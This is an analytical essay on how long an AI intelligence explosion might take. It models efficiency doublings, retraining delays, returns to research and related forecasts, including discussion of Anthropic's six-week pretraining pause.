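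If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2. Developers must then expand their research effort 1.78-fold for each doubling of efficiency to keep the doublings at regular intervals.

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the simplest assumption is that doubling efficiency doubles the amount of research the chips can do. R then doubles along with A, without any hiring. In the example, keeping a steady pace takes 1.78 times as much effort after each doubling. The AI supplies twice as much, so the next doubling comes sooner.

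Replacing R with A in the formula for the growth rate leaves A^(λ−β), multiplied by a constant. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), and each doubling lasts

b = 2^(β−λ)

times as long as the one before. This is the doubling ratio. In the example it is about 0.93, so each doubling is 7% shorter than the last.

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, or equivalently when b is below 1. But r alone doesn't determine b, because the same r can come from two large exponents or two small ones. The doubling ratio is 2^(λ(1/r − 1)), which is 0.63 when r = 3 and λ = 1. Forethought's simulation effectively uses 0.3 in place of λ, because it halves 0.6 to allow for experiment compute that doesn't grow. With the same r = 3, the doubling ratio is then 0.87. If the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take 2.7 months at a ratio of 0.63 and 5.8 months at 0.87. So even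 if r were known exactly, the length would still be uncertain by about a factor of two.

The step in which R doubles with A is also somewhat doubtful. A concerns the cost of training a model, whereas the amount of research an AI can do depends on the cost of running it and on how good its ideas are. Forethought deals with this in its simulation by redefining a doubling of "software" as an improvement that is as useful for AI research as running twice as many copies of the AI. This makes the algebra work, but converting an increase in ability into an equivalent number of copies takes a lot of guesswork.

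### Fading, steady and accelerating progress

Forethought illustrates the possible outcomes with a toy model in which progress consists of writing papers. At first the available chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months the same chips can run two AI researchers.

The length of the second doubling depends on how many papers it requires. If it requires six, the two AIs take three months to write them. If the third doubling requires 18, four AIs take 4.5 months. Progress slows in this case because the work triples with each doubling while the workforce only doubles.

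If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second doubling takes 1.5 months and the third just over one month, so progress accelerates even though improvements are getting harder to find. If each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the last, every doubling takes two months and growth is steady.

Diminishing returns therefore prevent an acceleration only if the returns diminish faster than the research workforce grows. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, progress accelerates if a 1% rise in A, through all its effects together, raises dA/dt by more than 1%. By their rough calibration, AI did not yet meet that condition in September 2026.

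Even if returns diminish too fast for an explosion, progress can still be fast for a while. Forethought gives an example in which the first doubling takes one month and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before. The next four doublings then take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year, on unchanged chips, before progress becomes much slower.

### Adding up the doublings

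The length of a take-off is the sum of its doublings. If the first takes a time D, the next takes D · b, the one after that D · b², and so on. For n doublings the total is

T = D · (1 − b^n) / (1 − b)

or simply n · D when b is exactly 1. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, and twenty by about a million. If the first doubling takes one month, the totals in months are as follows.

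| Doubling ratio (b) | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings | Unlimited doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 8.8 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 20 | No limit |
| 1.2 | 26 | 187 | No limit |

The total time depends heavily on the feedback. At b = 0.7, a thousandfold improvement takes about three months, and so does a millionfold improvement. At b = 1.2, a thousandfold improvement takes more than two years and a millionfold improvement takes more than 15. But no value of b brings either total below one month, because the first doubling takes a month.

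For ten doublings to fit into one hour, the first must take about 18 minutes at b = 0.7, or about half an hour with stronger feedback, at b = 0.5. Forethought assumes that AI software has recently been doubling every three months. To cut that to 18 minutes, research would have to run about 7,000 times as fast before feedback had any effect. Forethought's range for the initial speed-up, once AI has fully automated AI research, is 2 to 32 times. Anyone who predicts a take-off of minutes therefore needs a separate argument that the first doubling will be that fast, because feedback only shortens the later ones.

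One way to get a take-off of an hour from a slower start is to begin timing late. With a first doubling of one month and b = 0.7, the first 22 doublings take about 3.3 months, and the next ten take less than an hour. Timing only those ten would give a thousandfold improvement within an hour. But before they began, the process would already have run for more than three months and raised efficiency four-million-fold.

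### Yudkowsky's halving series

One of the earliest calculations of this kind comes from Extropians, a mailing list for enthusiasts of future technology. Yudkowsky (1996) began with the observation that computer power doubles every two years. Once computers do the research, he argued, it will double every two subjective years, meaning two years as the AI experiences them. An AI running at twice the speed gets through two subjective years in one calendar year. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, quotes the resulting series from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky. The first doubling takes two years and the second takes one, followed by "Six months - three months - 1.5 months ... Singularity."

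The intervals add up to four years. In the terms used above, D is two years and b is 0.5. The first doubling takes half of the total, and all the doublings after the tenth together take less than a day and a half. *Nanotechnology*, another message, makes the same argument but starts from a doubling time of eighteen months, which gives a total of three years. The feedback is the same, so the total shrinks in proportion to the first doubling time.

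A ratio of 0.5 is a very strong assumption. It corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0 in the growth equation, which means that twice as much thinking gives twice as much progress and improvements never get harder to find. Earlier in the exchange, Hanson had pointed out that improvements might get harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each one. Yudkowsky answered that faster computers would outrun any task, no matter how its difficulty grew. Hanson (1996) replied the next day that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky still needed an argument for a doubling every two subjective years.

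Hanson was right. The chip industry employed more and more researchers in the years when computer power doubled every two years, so the trend is no evidence that a constant number of researchers could have kept it going. Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's essay is now labelled "obsolete" and that Yudkowsky's later work does not endorse the argument from hardware trends.

### Why the equations reach infinity

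If b stays below 1 forever, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. In Forethought's accelerating example, the first doubling takes two months and each later one takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. In Yudkowsky's series, computer power becomes infinite after four years.

This result requires surprisingly weak assumptions. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec first assumed that each addition to human knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, speed grows exponentially. If computers add it, at a rate proportional to their speed, then speed becomes infinite on a definite date. Moravec then tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. The infinity disappears if speed is merely proportional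 to knowledge. It still occurs if speed grows as the square of knowledge, a case in which he had expected speed to stay finite, and in fact it occurs for any power above 1.

Such an equation can therefore reach infinity even when feedback is weak. At b = 0.99, it does so after a hundred times the length of the first doubling. If the first doubling takes one month, the first ten take 9.6 months, only slightly less than the ten months they would take under steady growth.

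No physical system can follow the equation to infinity. In Yudkowsky's series, the sixty-first doubling would have to take about 50 trillionths of a second. Light travels less than two centimetres in that time, so a signal could barely cross a large chip, and there would be no time for research. Software also has limits. As Forethought remarks, nobody will ever get the performance of a top human expert out of a basic calculator. The equation reaches infinity at a finite date, which shows only that b cannot stay constant until then.

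Chalmers accepts that physics rules out an endless series of improvements, but he thinks human thinking is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits. A hard take-off could still happen within those limits. If the limit is a billion times better than the starting point, or about thirty doublings, progress could accelerate through most of those doublings before the limit mattered. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for the case where AI capabilities become infinite in finite time, and define "self-sustaining acceleration" separately. Their condition for acceleration applies only at a given moment, because the strength of the feedback can change as AI improves.

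Forethought's simulation assumes that training efficiency has a limit, between a million and ten million billion times above the first AI that can fully automate AI research. This range involves a fair amount of guesswork. Each time software doubles, r falls by the same amount, until it reaches zero at the limit. With Forethought's central starting value of 1.2, r falls to 1 after one-sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from then on. With a starting value of 3, progress accelerates for two-thirds of the doublings. In both cases the take-off is S-shaped, and whether it counts as hard depends on how much of the rise happens before progress starts to slow. Forethought admits that r could instead fall much sooner, or stay high until software is close to the limit.

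### The three quantities that fix a length

The duration of the first doubling, the doubling ratio and the number of doublings to the end point therefore determine the length of a take-off. If the ratio changes, as it does in Forethought's simulation, the same calculation uses the whole sequence of ratios. People who disagree about the length of a take-off must disagree about at least one of these quantities, though in the older debates it is often hard to tell which.

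The number of doublings is the least settled assumption, because nobody knows how many separate a superhuman AI researcher from superintelligence, however superintelligence is defined. Chess shows why the number is hard to estimate. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the strength of chess programs over more than thirty years in Elo points, the standard rating scale. Computing power and chess algorithms both improved exponentially, but ratings rose in a nearly straight line. The post cites this as a reason to doubt that exponential inputs lead to an explosion of intelligence.

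But the straight line comes partly from how Elo ratings are defined. A lead of 100 points gives an expected score of 64%, whether the players are beginners or champions, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. A straight line in Elo points therefore means an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. We can't tell from chess ratings whether a thousandfold gain in efficiency would make an AI researcher slightly better than the best people or vastly better.

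This uncertainty matters more when the doubling ratio, b, is higher. If the first doubling takes a month, moving the end point from ten doublings to twenty adds about three days at b = 0.7, ten months at b = 1 and more than 13 years at b = 1.2. Forecasts that assume weak feedback therefore need a more precise definition of superintelligence than those that assume strong feedback.

In every case, halving the length of the first doubling halves the total time. Forethought's central assumptions are a recent doubling time of three months, an eightfold initial speed-up, and returns that start at 1.2 and decline slowly. Under these assumptions, the first doubling takes about 11 days and the first ten take roughly 100 days. If only the initial speed-up changed, the first ten doublings would take about 400 days with a twofold speed-up and about 25 days with a 32-fold one.

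## How long must one round of improvement take?

A round of improvement starts with an idea for a better AI and ends when that AI begins work on the next idea. The algebra of doublings treats each round as instantaneous, so a more efficient algorithm makes the AI researchers more productive on the day they find it. In practice, developers have to test the idea first, and for many ideas they then have to train a new model, which can occupy a large data centre for months. These delays matter most at the start, because the whole take-off can't be shorter than its first doubling.

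One round of improvement may produce half a doubling of efficiency or several doublings, because a single training run can apply everything researchers have discovered since the last run.

### The steps, and what each one waits for

Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and chips run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that each limits how useful the other is. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, and there is nothing worth running on the chips until researchers write the tests. If an idea works, several more steps follow before the AI doing the research is any better.

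| Step | What happens | What mostly sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Researchers decide what to try | Thinking |
| Code | They write a program that tries it | Thinking |
| Experiment | Chips train or run a small model that includes the change | Computing |
| Training run | Chips train a full-size model that includes the successful changes | Computing |
| Testing | The developer measures the model's abilities and checks its safety | Thinking, computing and sometimes the outside world |
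| Deployment | The model starts work on AI research | The developer's decision |

Faster thinking directly shortens the first two steps and can indirectly shorten the experiments. Forethought expects AI researchers to catch bugs before a test starts, choose more informative tests, and stop each test once it has given the important result. They could also run smaller tests and extrapolate from the results. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

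Experiments have no standard length, because a developer can shorten one by using more chips. A test that uses a thousandth of the compute of a 100-day training run takes 2.4 hours on all of that run's chips, or 100 days on a thousandth of them. Developers want to run many tests at once, so they rarely give one test all their chips. A change that works in a small model may not work in a large one, or may not prove useful. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, treats small-scale success, large-scale success and usefulness as separate stages, and expects AI to learn the last one slowly because real usefulness is hard to measure.

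Training runs are easier to estimate. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, gives about three months for the most capable models of March 2025, and one to two years between one frontier model and the next. If a round took a year, including three months of training, and AI cut the time for every other step to zero, rounds would be only four times as fast, however capable the AI was. This overstates the problem a little, since researchers keep working while a model trains. But their discoveries don't make the AI researchers better until someone uses them to train a model.

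Epoch AI has argued that the time from starting a project to releasing a product grows as developers use more compute. That would make rounds longer, at least while developers are still adding chips. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of chips is fixed, and developers can choose to make runs shorter.

### Paying for shorter runs

Forethought's main paper on the software intelligence explosion treats training time as one of the two major obstacles to it. If each generation of AI can design a successor only somewhat better than itself, and each successor takes months to train, progress could be slow even with plenty of ideas. Most of that time goes on pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's behaviour and improves particular skills, has traditionally been much shorter, although developers now rely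 on it more than they did.

Forethought replies that developers choose the length of a training run by weighing the benefit of finishing early against the price of chips and the better model that a longer run would produce. If progress were very fast, a model that took months to train would be out of date by the time it was finished, so developers would choose shorter runs. They could use part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the runs.

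In Forethought's example, training runs start out taking two months, and better algorithms then make training 30 times as efficient. The developer can use this gain in several ways without adding chips.

| Use of the 30-fold gain | Length of the run | Effective compute of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| All on ability | 60 days | 30 times the old model's |
| Split | 20 days | 10 times |
| All on speed | 2 days | The same |

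Forethought suggests splitting efficiency gains between larger models and shorter training runs. The developer gives up a factor of three in effective compute to train a model ten times "larger" in 20 days. If every run can be somewhat shorter than the last, training delays the explosion without preventing it. Forethought admits that this may fail, because keeping progress accelerating might require all the efficiency gains, leaving none for shorter runs.

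The research note estimates how much the trade slows progress. Its central guess is that, without retraining, software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. The AI then does its research twice as fast, but a training run of unchanged length would hold it back, so a sixth doubling is used to halve the run. This raises the doubling ratio, b, from 0.87 to 0.89. If the first doubling takes one month, the time for unlimited doublings rises from 7.7 months to 9.2, or about 20%.

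Retraining slows a take-off by a larger proportion when the feedback is stronger. Suppose the pace would otherwise double with every doubling of software, as in Yudkowsky's halving series. With retraining, it doubles only with every second doubling of software. Each doubling of software then takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, instead of half as long, and the whole series takes 3.4 months instead of 2.

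The 20% figure assumes that developers gradually shortened their training runs as AI took over the research. The note also has a simple spreadsheet model that assumes they did not. In this model, a developer finishes the first AI that can automate research after a 100-day run, and software then improves about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The developer uses half of its chips to search for better algorithms and the other half to keep training the AI. The model calculates the number of months until ability becomes infinite, which in reality means until some other limit takes over.

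| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Months without retraining | Months with retraining, first run 100 days | Months with retraining, first run 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

Retraining makes the explosion roughly three times as long when the first training run takes 100 days, because new training adds only slowly to what the AI has already learned. After 60 days of training with better algorithms, the AI's accumulated effective compute has risen only 1.6-fold. Forethought concludes from results like these that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely, unless training runs have already become much shorter or developers find large gains that need no retraining. Runs of a month or less would make such a fast explosion much more plausible.

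Training time is a serious obstacle to a take-off of days, but a weak one to a take-off of several months. Whether it makes the take-off 20% longer or three times as long also depends on whether AI takes over research gradually or all at once. AI already does a growing share of that research, so the gradual case looks closer to what is happening. Developers would still have to shorten their training runs in practice, and they can't always do that by using the chips differently, because a run consists of many adjustments that must happen in order.

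This route can also shorten runs only so far. If developers always use one in every six doublings of efficiency to shorten runs, a millionfold rise in efficiency cuts a 100-day run to ten days. A rise of ten million billion times, the top of Forethought's range for possible efficiency gains, cuts it to about five hours. Developers could shorten runs faster by using a larger share of the doublings for speed, but each new model would then be a smaller improvement on the last.

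### What happened when forecasters added the training run

The AI Futures Project originally left this delay out of its forecasting model. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the model now simulates the training run of the leading developer's best AI. In the model, better software now makes that AI's subsequent training more effective, so its ability rises as training accumulates instead of all at once.

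The change made very fast take-offs less likely, but the AI Futures Project described the overall result only as a "somewhat slower" take-off. This roughly fits Forethought's analysis. Simulated take-offs slow down a lot when software would otherwise have doubled every few days, because hardly any training can happen between doublings, but they slow down much less when doubling takes months.

Brendan Halstead, one of the co-authors, further adjusted his own forecast because real AI research has more steps than the model includes, and some must wait for others to finish. He gave each simulated take-off a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months. Take-off here runs from the automated coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

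By itself, this adjustment removes a quarter of the probability of a take-off shorter than six months and changes nothing else. If 20% of the simulations had finished within six months, 15% would after the adjustment. Halstead evidently thinks unknown delays are a real possibility but not the most likely case.

The 25% is a judgement not based on data, but there is a decent reason to make some allowance. Halstead's example of a delay that the project had overlooked was retraining, which the forecasters had added only recently. They may well have left out other steps too. Such omissions nearly always make a take-off look too short, because a missing step takes no time in the simulation.

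### Six weeks without a training run

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its latest model for at least six weeks to strengthen the company's security and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches human values and intentions), as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the decision. According to the essay announcing it, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, pretraining would start in January instead of November, a "very substantial" delay.

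In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by much less, a median of two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

Six weeks can turn into three days mainly because Anthropic's research continues while the run is postponed. Its staff keep looking for better algorithms in November and December, and the run that starts in January can use whatever they find. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is a guess, six weeks of growth would make each calculation in the later run about 30% more effective, so the January model should be better than the November model would have been.

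Meanwhile the company does its research with a slightly older AI. Losing two or three days of research in six weeks is equivalent to working 5 to 7% more slowly. That slowdown is plausible if the new AI would have made researchers only a little faster.

Lifland's estimate for a waiting period supports this explanation. Amodei has also proposed that developers wait before using any new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that if a developer did this throughout take-off, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A two-week wait would therefore cause a longer delay than six weeks without pretraining, because the wait applies to every new model and each slightly slower round delays the ones after it.

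Even that effect is modest. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the same forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence) and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

Retraining causes less delay in these results than in the spreadsheet, where it triples the length of an explosion, because less progress is waiting to be trained in. At a tenfold gain a year, efficiency doubles in about 3.6 months, so a six-week delay holds up less than half a doubling. In the spreadsheet, software doubles about every month, so a 100-day run holds up roughly three doublings. The same six-week delay would hold up far more progress in the middle of a take-off than at the end of 2026.

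Amodei's description isn't necessarily wrong either. He was describing competition among the leading American companies, which are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of a lead. But the two-to-three-day figure comes from a model, and nobody has observed it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reported that the same model had recently underestimated how much AI was speeding up AI research, so the direction of the result is more reliable than the number of days.

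Developers can also improve a model a good deal after pretraining, so progress could continue during a pause in pretraining. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers agree on limits based on how well their models predict text, and listed as one weakness that such limits miss progress made outside pretraining. Pretraining still matters a great deal, though. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses the proposal and its accompanying graph, which shows that pretraining had improved remarkably fast over the past year or so.

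### Rounds of hours or minutes

A take-off of one hour would need a first doubling of half an hour or less, and every frontier training run takes far longer than that. Most of the early predictions that a take-off would last hours came from people who pictured an AI editing its own program, so the new version could start work as soon as it was written. A modern model could complete rounds that short only if its improvements took effect without retraining.

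Better software around a finished model might improve it without more training. Developers can give the model clearer instructions, a web browser, or a program that lets several copies divide up a task. Forethought cites an analysis in which single innovations applied after pretraining often raised efficiency more than fivefold, and occasionally about a hundredfold. Some of these innovations involve fine-tuning, which does require training.

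A fivefold gain is 2.3 doublings and a hundredfold gain is 6.6, and a developer could apply some of these gains in an afternoon. But they hold only in particular domains. A calculator greatly improves a model's arithmetic but does little for its choice of experiments. A take-off also needs a long series of such gains, and one hundredfold gain doesn't imply that another will follow.

Testing also takes time, even when training does not. An AI can try new instructions on short puzzles in minutes. But to find out whether the instructions make it better at day-long research projects, somebody has to run it on such projects with and without them. Running the AI faster shortens the thinking in those projects but not the experiments.

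A developer could also reduce the computing power needed to run the finished model, so that the same chips support more AI researchers, or faster ones. An informal analysis that Forethought cites found that the cost of running language models of equal performance had halved about every 3.6 months since November 2021. Forethought thinks better software accounts for most of this drop, although cheaper chips and thinner profit margins contributed.

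That trend overstates what anyone can gain from an existing model, because it includes newly trained models that match older ones at lower cost. Some methods do work on a finished model, such as quantisation, which stores each of the model's numbers with fewer digits so that it produces text faster. But a number stored in 16 binary digits can shrink to eight or four and not much further. A few doublings in speed could arrive quickly this way, and they would give the developer more thinking of the same quality.

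Forethought leaves both sorts of gain out of its spreadsheet but accepts that they could allow a very fast take-off if they were big enough. It also mentions the more radical possibility that AI researchers could abandon training and design their successors explicitly, as programmers designed AI before machine learning. This would eliminate the delay. However, people tried for decades to build general intelligence that way and failed, so succeeding would take a discovery that nobody can currently describe.

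The remaining option is learning during use, in which a model keeps adjusting its own weights as it works, without a separate training run. This would remove the delay between finding an improvement and training it in, but the calculations would still have to be done. The spreadsheet with continual retraining is close to this case, since half of the chips train the AI all the time, and it still takes months.

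Under the same assumptions, for the AI's accumulated effective compute to double in one hour, the new training methods would have to be 4,800 times as efficient as the old ones, which is about twelve doublings of efficiency. The original 100-day run lasted 2,400 hours, and if half of the chips go on training the AI, one hour adds as much calculation as half an hour of that run.

An improvement of that size may be possible. Forethought notes that the first AI able to automate AI research will probably have used orders of magnitude more computation in training than a human brain uses in growing up, which means much better ways of learning may exist. But the developer would have to find them during longer rounds before a round could take an hour.

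## Do improvements become harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them?

Even if AI does all AI research, progress could slow down if each improvement takes more additional research than the last one made possible. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that this may not follow if ideas become harder to find. With a fixed stock of chips, the outcome depends on whether r, the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort, is above 1.

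### Other technologies

Research has become less productive in most industries that economists have measured. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity had fallen in farming and medicine. Across the American economy, productivity grew by 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 but by only 0.40% a year between 2004 and 2014, although the number of researchers kept rising exponentially.

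Such figures, which critics often cite against an intelligence explosion, show only that a research team of constant size would have slowed down. An AI workforce would grow with every improvement, so whether its progress sped up would depend on how much extra effort each doubling took. Chip density doubled about twenty times over those decades while the number of researchers doubled just over four times, which gives an r of about 5. If denser chips had automatically supplied chip researchers in the same proportion, progress would have accelerated dramatically. Ideas also became harder to find across the whole economy, but there the number of researchers grew much faster than productivity. That puts r well below 1, so progress would have slowed even with the same feedback.

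### Estimates for software

In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) estimated r for several kinds of software. Their best data came from Stockfish, the chess program, and gave an r of 0.825. At that value, ten doublings of efficiency take about 15 months if the first takes one month and λ is 0.6, the value Forethought uses. For four other fields, they gave ranges with a 90% chance of containing the true value. The last two columns of the table show how long ten doublings would take at each end of these ranges, on the same assumptions.

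| Software | Range for r | Ten doublings, lowest r | Ten doublings, highest r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 | 16 months | 4 months |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 0.46 to 3.67 | 18 years | 4 months |
| SAT solvers (which check whether logical conditions can all hold) | 1.28 to 6.90 | 7 months | 3 months |
| Linear programming (used to plan deliveries, for example) | 0.25 to 3.10 | Over 10,000 years | 4 months |

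Three of the four ranges include 1, so for most of these fields the data don't show whether progress would speed up. Ten doublings can take centuries if r is low, and still take about three months at the highest r.

*GATE* summarises the same work as average returns of about 1.25 across a range of fields, at which ten doublings take seven months. However, returns were below 1 in the field with the best data. *GATE* also allows for roughly tenfold uncertainty in β, the exponent for how quickly improvements get harder to find.

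Forethought took a simpler approach and compared how fast software improves with how fast the number of researchers grows. If efficiency doubles more often than the research workforce does, r is above 1. The compute needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. It doubled every four to six months for translation and every 25 days for the video game Dota, though the Dota figure covers a short period. Among algorithms in general, nearly half the families studied had hardly improved on large problems for decades.

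Forethought gave most weight to language models. Epoch AI had estimated that their training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% range of five to 14 months. Forethought used a doubling time of six months, partly to allow for improvements that developers make after training. It concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing.

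That conclusion is sensitive to small changes in the estimates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers at leading developers have been growing two- to threefold a year, or doubling every eight to 12 months. If efficiency doubles every six months, r is between 1.3 and 2.0, but if it doubles every eight months, r is between 0.9 and 1.5.

Research effort also includes the chips that run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. The next table weights staff at one-third and chips at two-thirds, roughly in line with an estimate that a third of the cost of developing models went on researchers' pay. It uses assumed growth rates of 2.5-fold a year for staff and 3.3-fold for chips, and four published estimates of efficiency growth.

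| Yearly growth in efficiency | r, counting staff only | r, counting staff and chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining at the largest scales) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all methods) | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold (all methods, a personal guess) | 2.5 | 2.1 |

Either choice can move r from one side of 1 to the other. The tenfold figure is a guess from Epoch AI's article on algorithmic progress, and anyone who accepts it should find an acceleration quite plausible. Someone who counts only pretraining, and counts chips as effort, should expect progress to stay steady or slow down.

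Dividing one growth rate by another is also risky. Erdil and colleagues found that this shortcut overestimated the returns in computer chess, probably by a lot. It is reliable only if effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time. If a field stops hiring, for instance, its software will keep improving for a while, and dividing those gains by almost no growth in effort makes r too high. If a field has just begun hiring much faster, r will be too low. This may be true of leading AI developers, which have expanded very quickly.

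An r above 1 also doesn't guarantee that ability heads towards infinity at a finite date, although simple models suggest it does. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that this requires the time for each round of improvement to rapidly approach zero. Progress can instead be faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity, a possibility the paper argues modelers have neglected. Rounds might not shrink fast enough because training runs and experiments take time.

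### Why the past may mislead

All these estimates come from periods when researchers' computers were getting faster. Some of the progress attributed to extra researchers must have come from extra chips, which let them test more ideas. In a software intelligence explosion the chips stay the same, so estimates of r based on staff numbers alone are probably too high.

Some discoveries, such as the transformer, also bring larger gains in larger training runs. Someone who compares old and new methods at today's scale would credit the whole gain to research, even though part of it would not have appeared in the smaller runs that older chips allowed.

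Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this counts against an explosion but thinks the effect is small. He guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, and compute grows too little in that time to inflate the result much. This is a good answer for measurements inside companies if his guess is right, but a weaker one for the published estimates, many of which compare methods developed years apart.

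Other errors probably make estimates of r too low. Developers use ideas from universities and from one another, so their own staff account for only part of their progress. If the wider field has grown more slowly than the leading companies, total effort has grown more slowly than those companies' staff numbers suggest. Efficiency measures also mostly count reductions in the compute needed for tasks AI could already do. Forethought points out that new abilities have added more to AI's usefulness than these reductions have, and that methods such as training a model on people's judgements of its answers improved it in ways that efficiency figures only partly capture.

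The hardest problem is that past data describe fields that hired more researchers of about the same ability, while AI progress could also produce smarter ones. A thousand average physicists might never have found general relativity, and they would certainly have duplicated a lot of one another's work. If greater intelligence helps in ways that adding researchers doesn't, estimates based on headcount understate how much AI progress speeds up further progress. Cunningham and colleagues consider the returns to intelligence poorly understood, and suggest measuring directly how much each gain in AI ability speeds up research.

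### Research taste

The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this problem by modelling "research taste", skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. In its model, AI first automates coding, so developers can set up experiments faster. But chips limit how many experiments they can run, so faster coding eventually adds very little. Better taste still helps, because they learn more from each experiment.

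The project therefore compares how quickly AI's taste improves with how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of efficiency takes 1.4 times as much research progress as the last, and the developer can't run more experiments than before. If the improved AI learns 1.6 times as much from each experiment, the next doubling takes 12.5% less time. If it learns only 1.2 times as much, the next doubling takes 17% more time. The project calls the accelerating case a "taste-only singularity" because it needs no extra chips and no further improvement in coding.

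This seems a better description of what smarter AI researchers would contribute, but it is harder to measure. Developers can count chips and employees, but taste has no agreed unit, and nobody has data on researchers with better taste than the best people. The project says that many of the model's inputs are intuitive guesses, so its simulations vary a lot. In some, AI goes from superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence in months. In others, the intelligence explosion stops before that point, and developers need more chips to reach it.

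### Picking the low apples

An AI may also be better at finding some improvements than others. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare research to picking apples from a tree. An AI picks low apples quickly and cheaply but can't reach the high ones, while people are slow but can reach the whole tree. In their simplest version,

share of apples left = h · e^(−pP − mM) + (1 − h) · e^(−pP)

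where h is the share within the AI's reach. P and M are the amounts spent on people and machines, and p and m are the rates at which each finds apples.

If half the apples on a tree are within an AI's reach, and it picks half of the remaining reachable ones each week, then 75% of all the apples are left after one week, 62.5% after two, and 53% after four. The share never falls below 50%. A person working alone at the same weekly cost might take ten weeks to pick half of the apples and another ten to pick half of the rest. That person draws level with the AI in the tenth week, and after twenty weeks has only 25% of the apples left to pick. So an AI can be far more productive than a person over a month and still be unable to replace one over a year.

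The best plan in the model is to pay for AI first and switch to people once the low apples run short. When people resume, fewer apples are left, but they find the same percentage of the remaining apples each week as before. The AI has therefore given research a one-off jump without making it permanently faster. Each new AI model makes higher apples reachable and brings another jump. Most models of self-improvement can't represent this pattern because they summarise all past research in a single number, such as A in the growth equation. That number could be the same for two developers with equally efficient software, even if one had much more easy work left.

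The evidence from early 2026 fits the model fairly well. In one public competition, people try to train a copy of GPT-2, a small language model, as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, 77 records have cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.4. A new training method invented by human competitors cut the time by 21%. Cunningham and Shetty describe two contributions from AI systems that applied standard programming tricks and cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

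Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, let an AI agent work on a similar task for two days. It tried about 700 changes, and the roughly 20 that worked gave a combined gain of about 11%. Karpathy said the gains were real and that he had missed them himself, but that they weren't groundbreaking research. Six or seven gains of that size would double efficiency, but the apple-picking model implies that each repeat of the run would yield much less than the one before.

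Larger gains have come from narrower problems. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that writes and tests many variants of a program, sped up an important part of the training software for Google's Gemini models by 23%. Agents have also improved the programs around finished models, which are cheap to test. Cunningham and Shetty expect pretraining to be harder to improve, because testing an idea at full scale is expensive.

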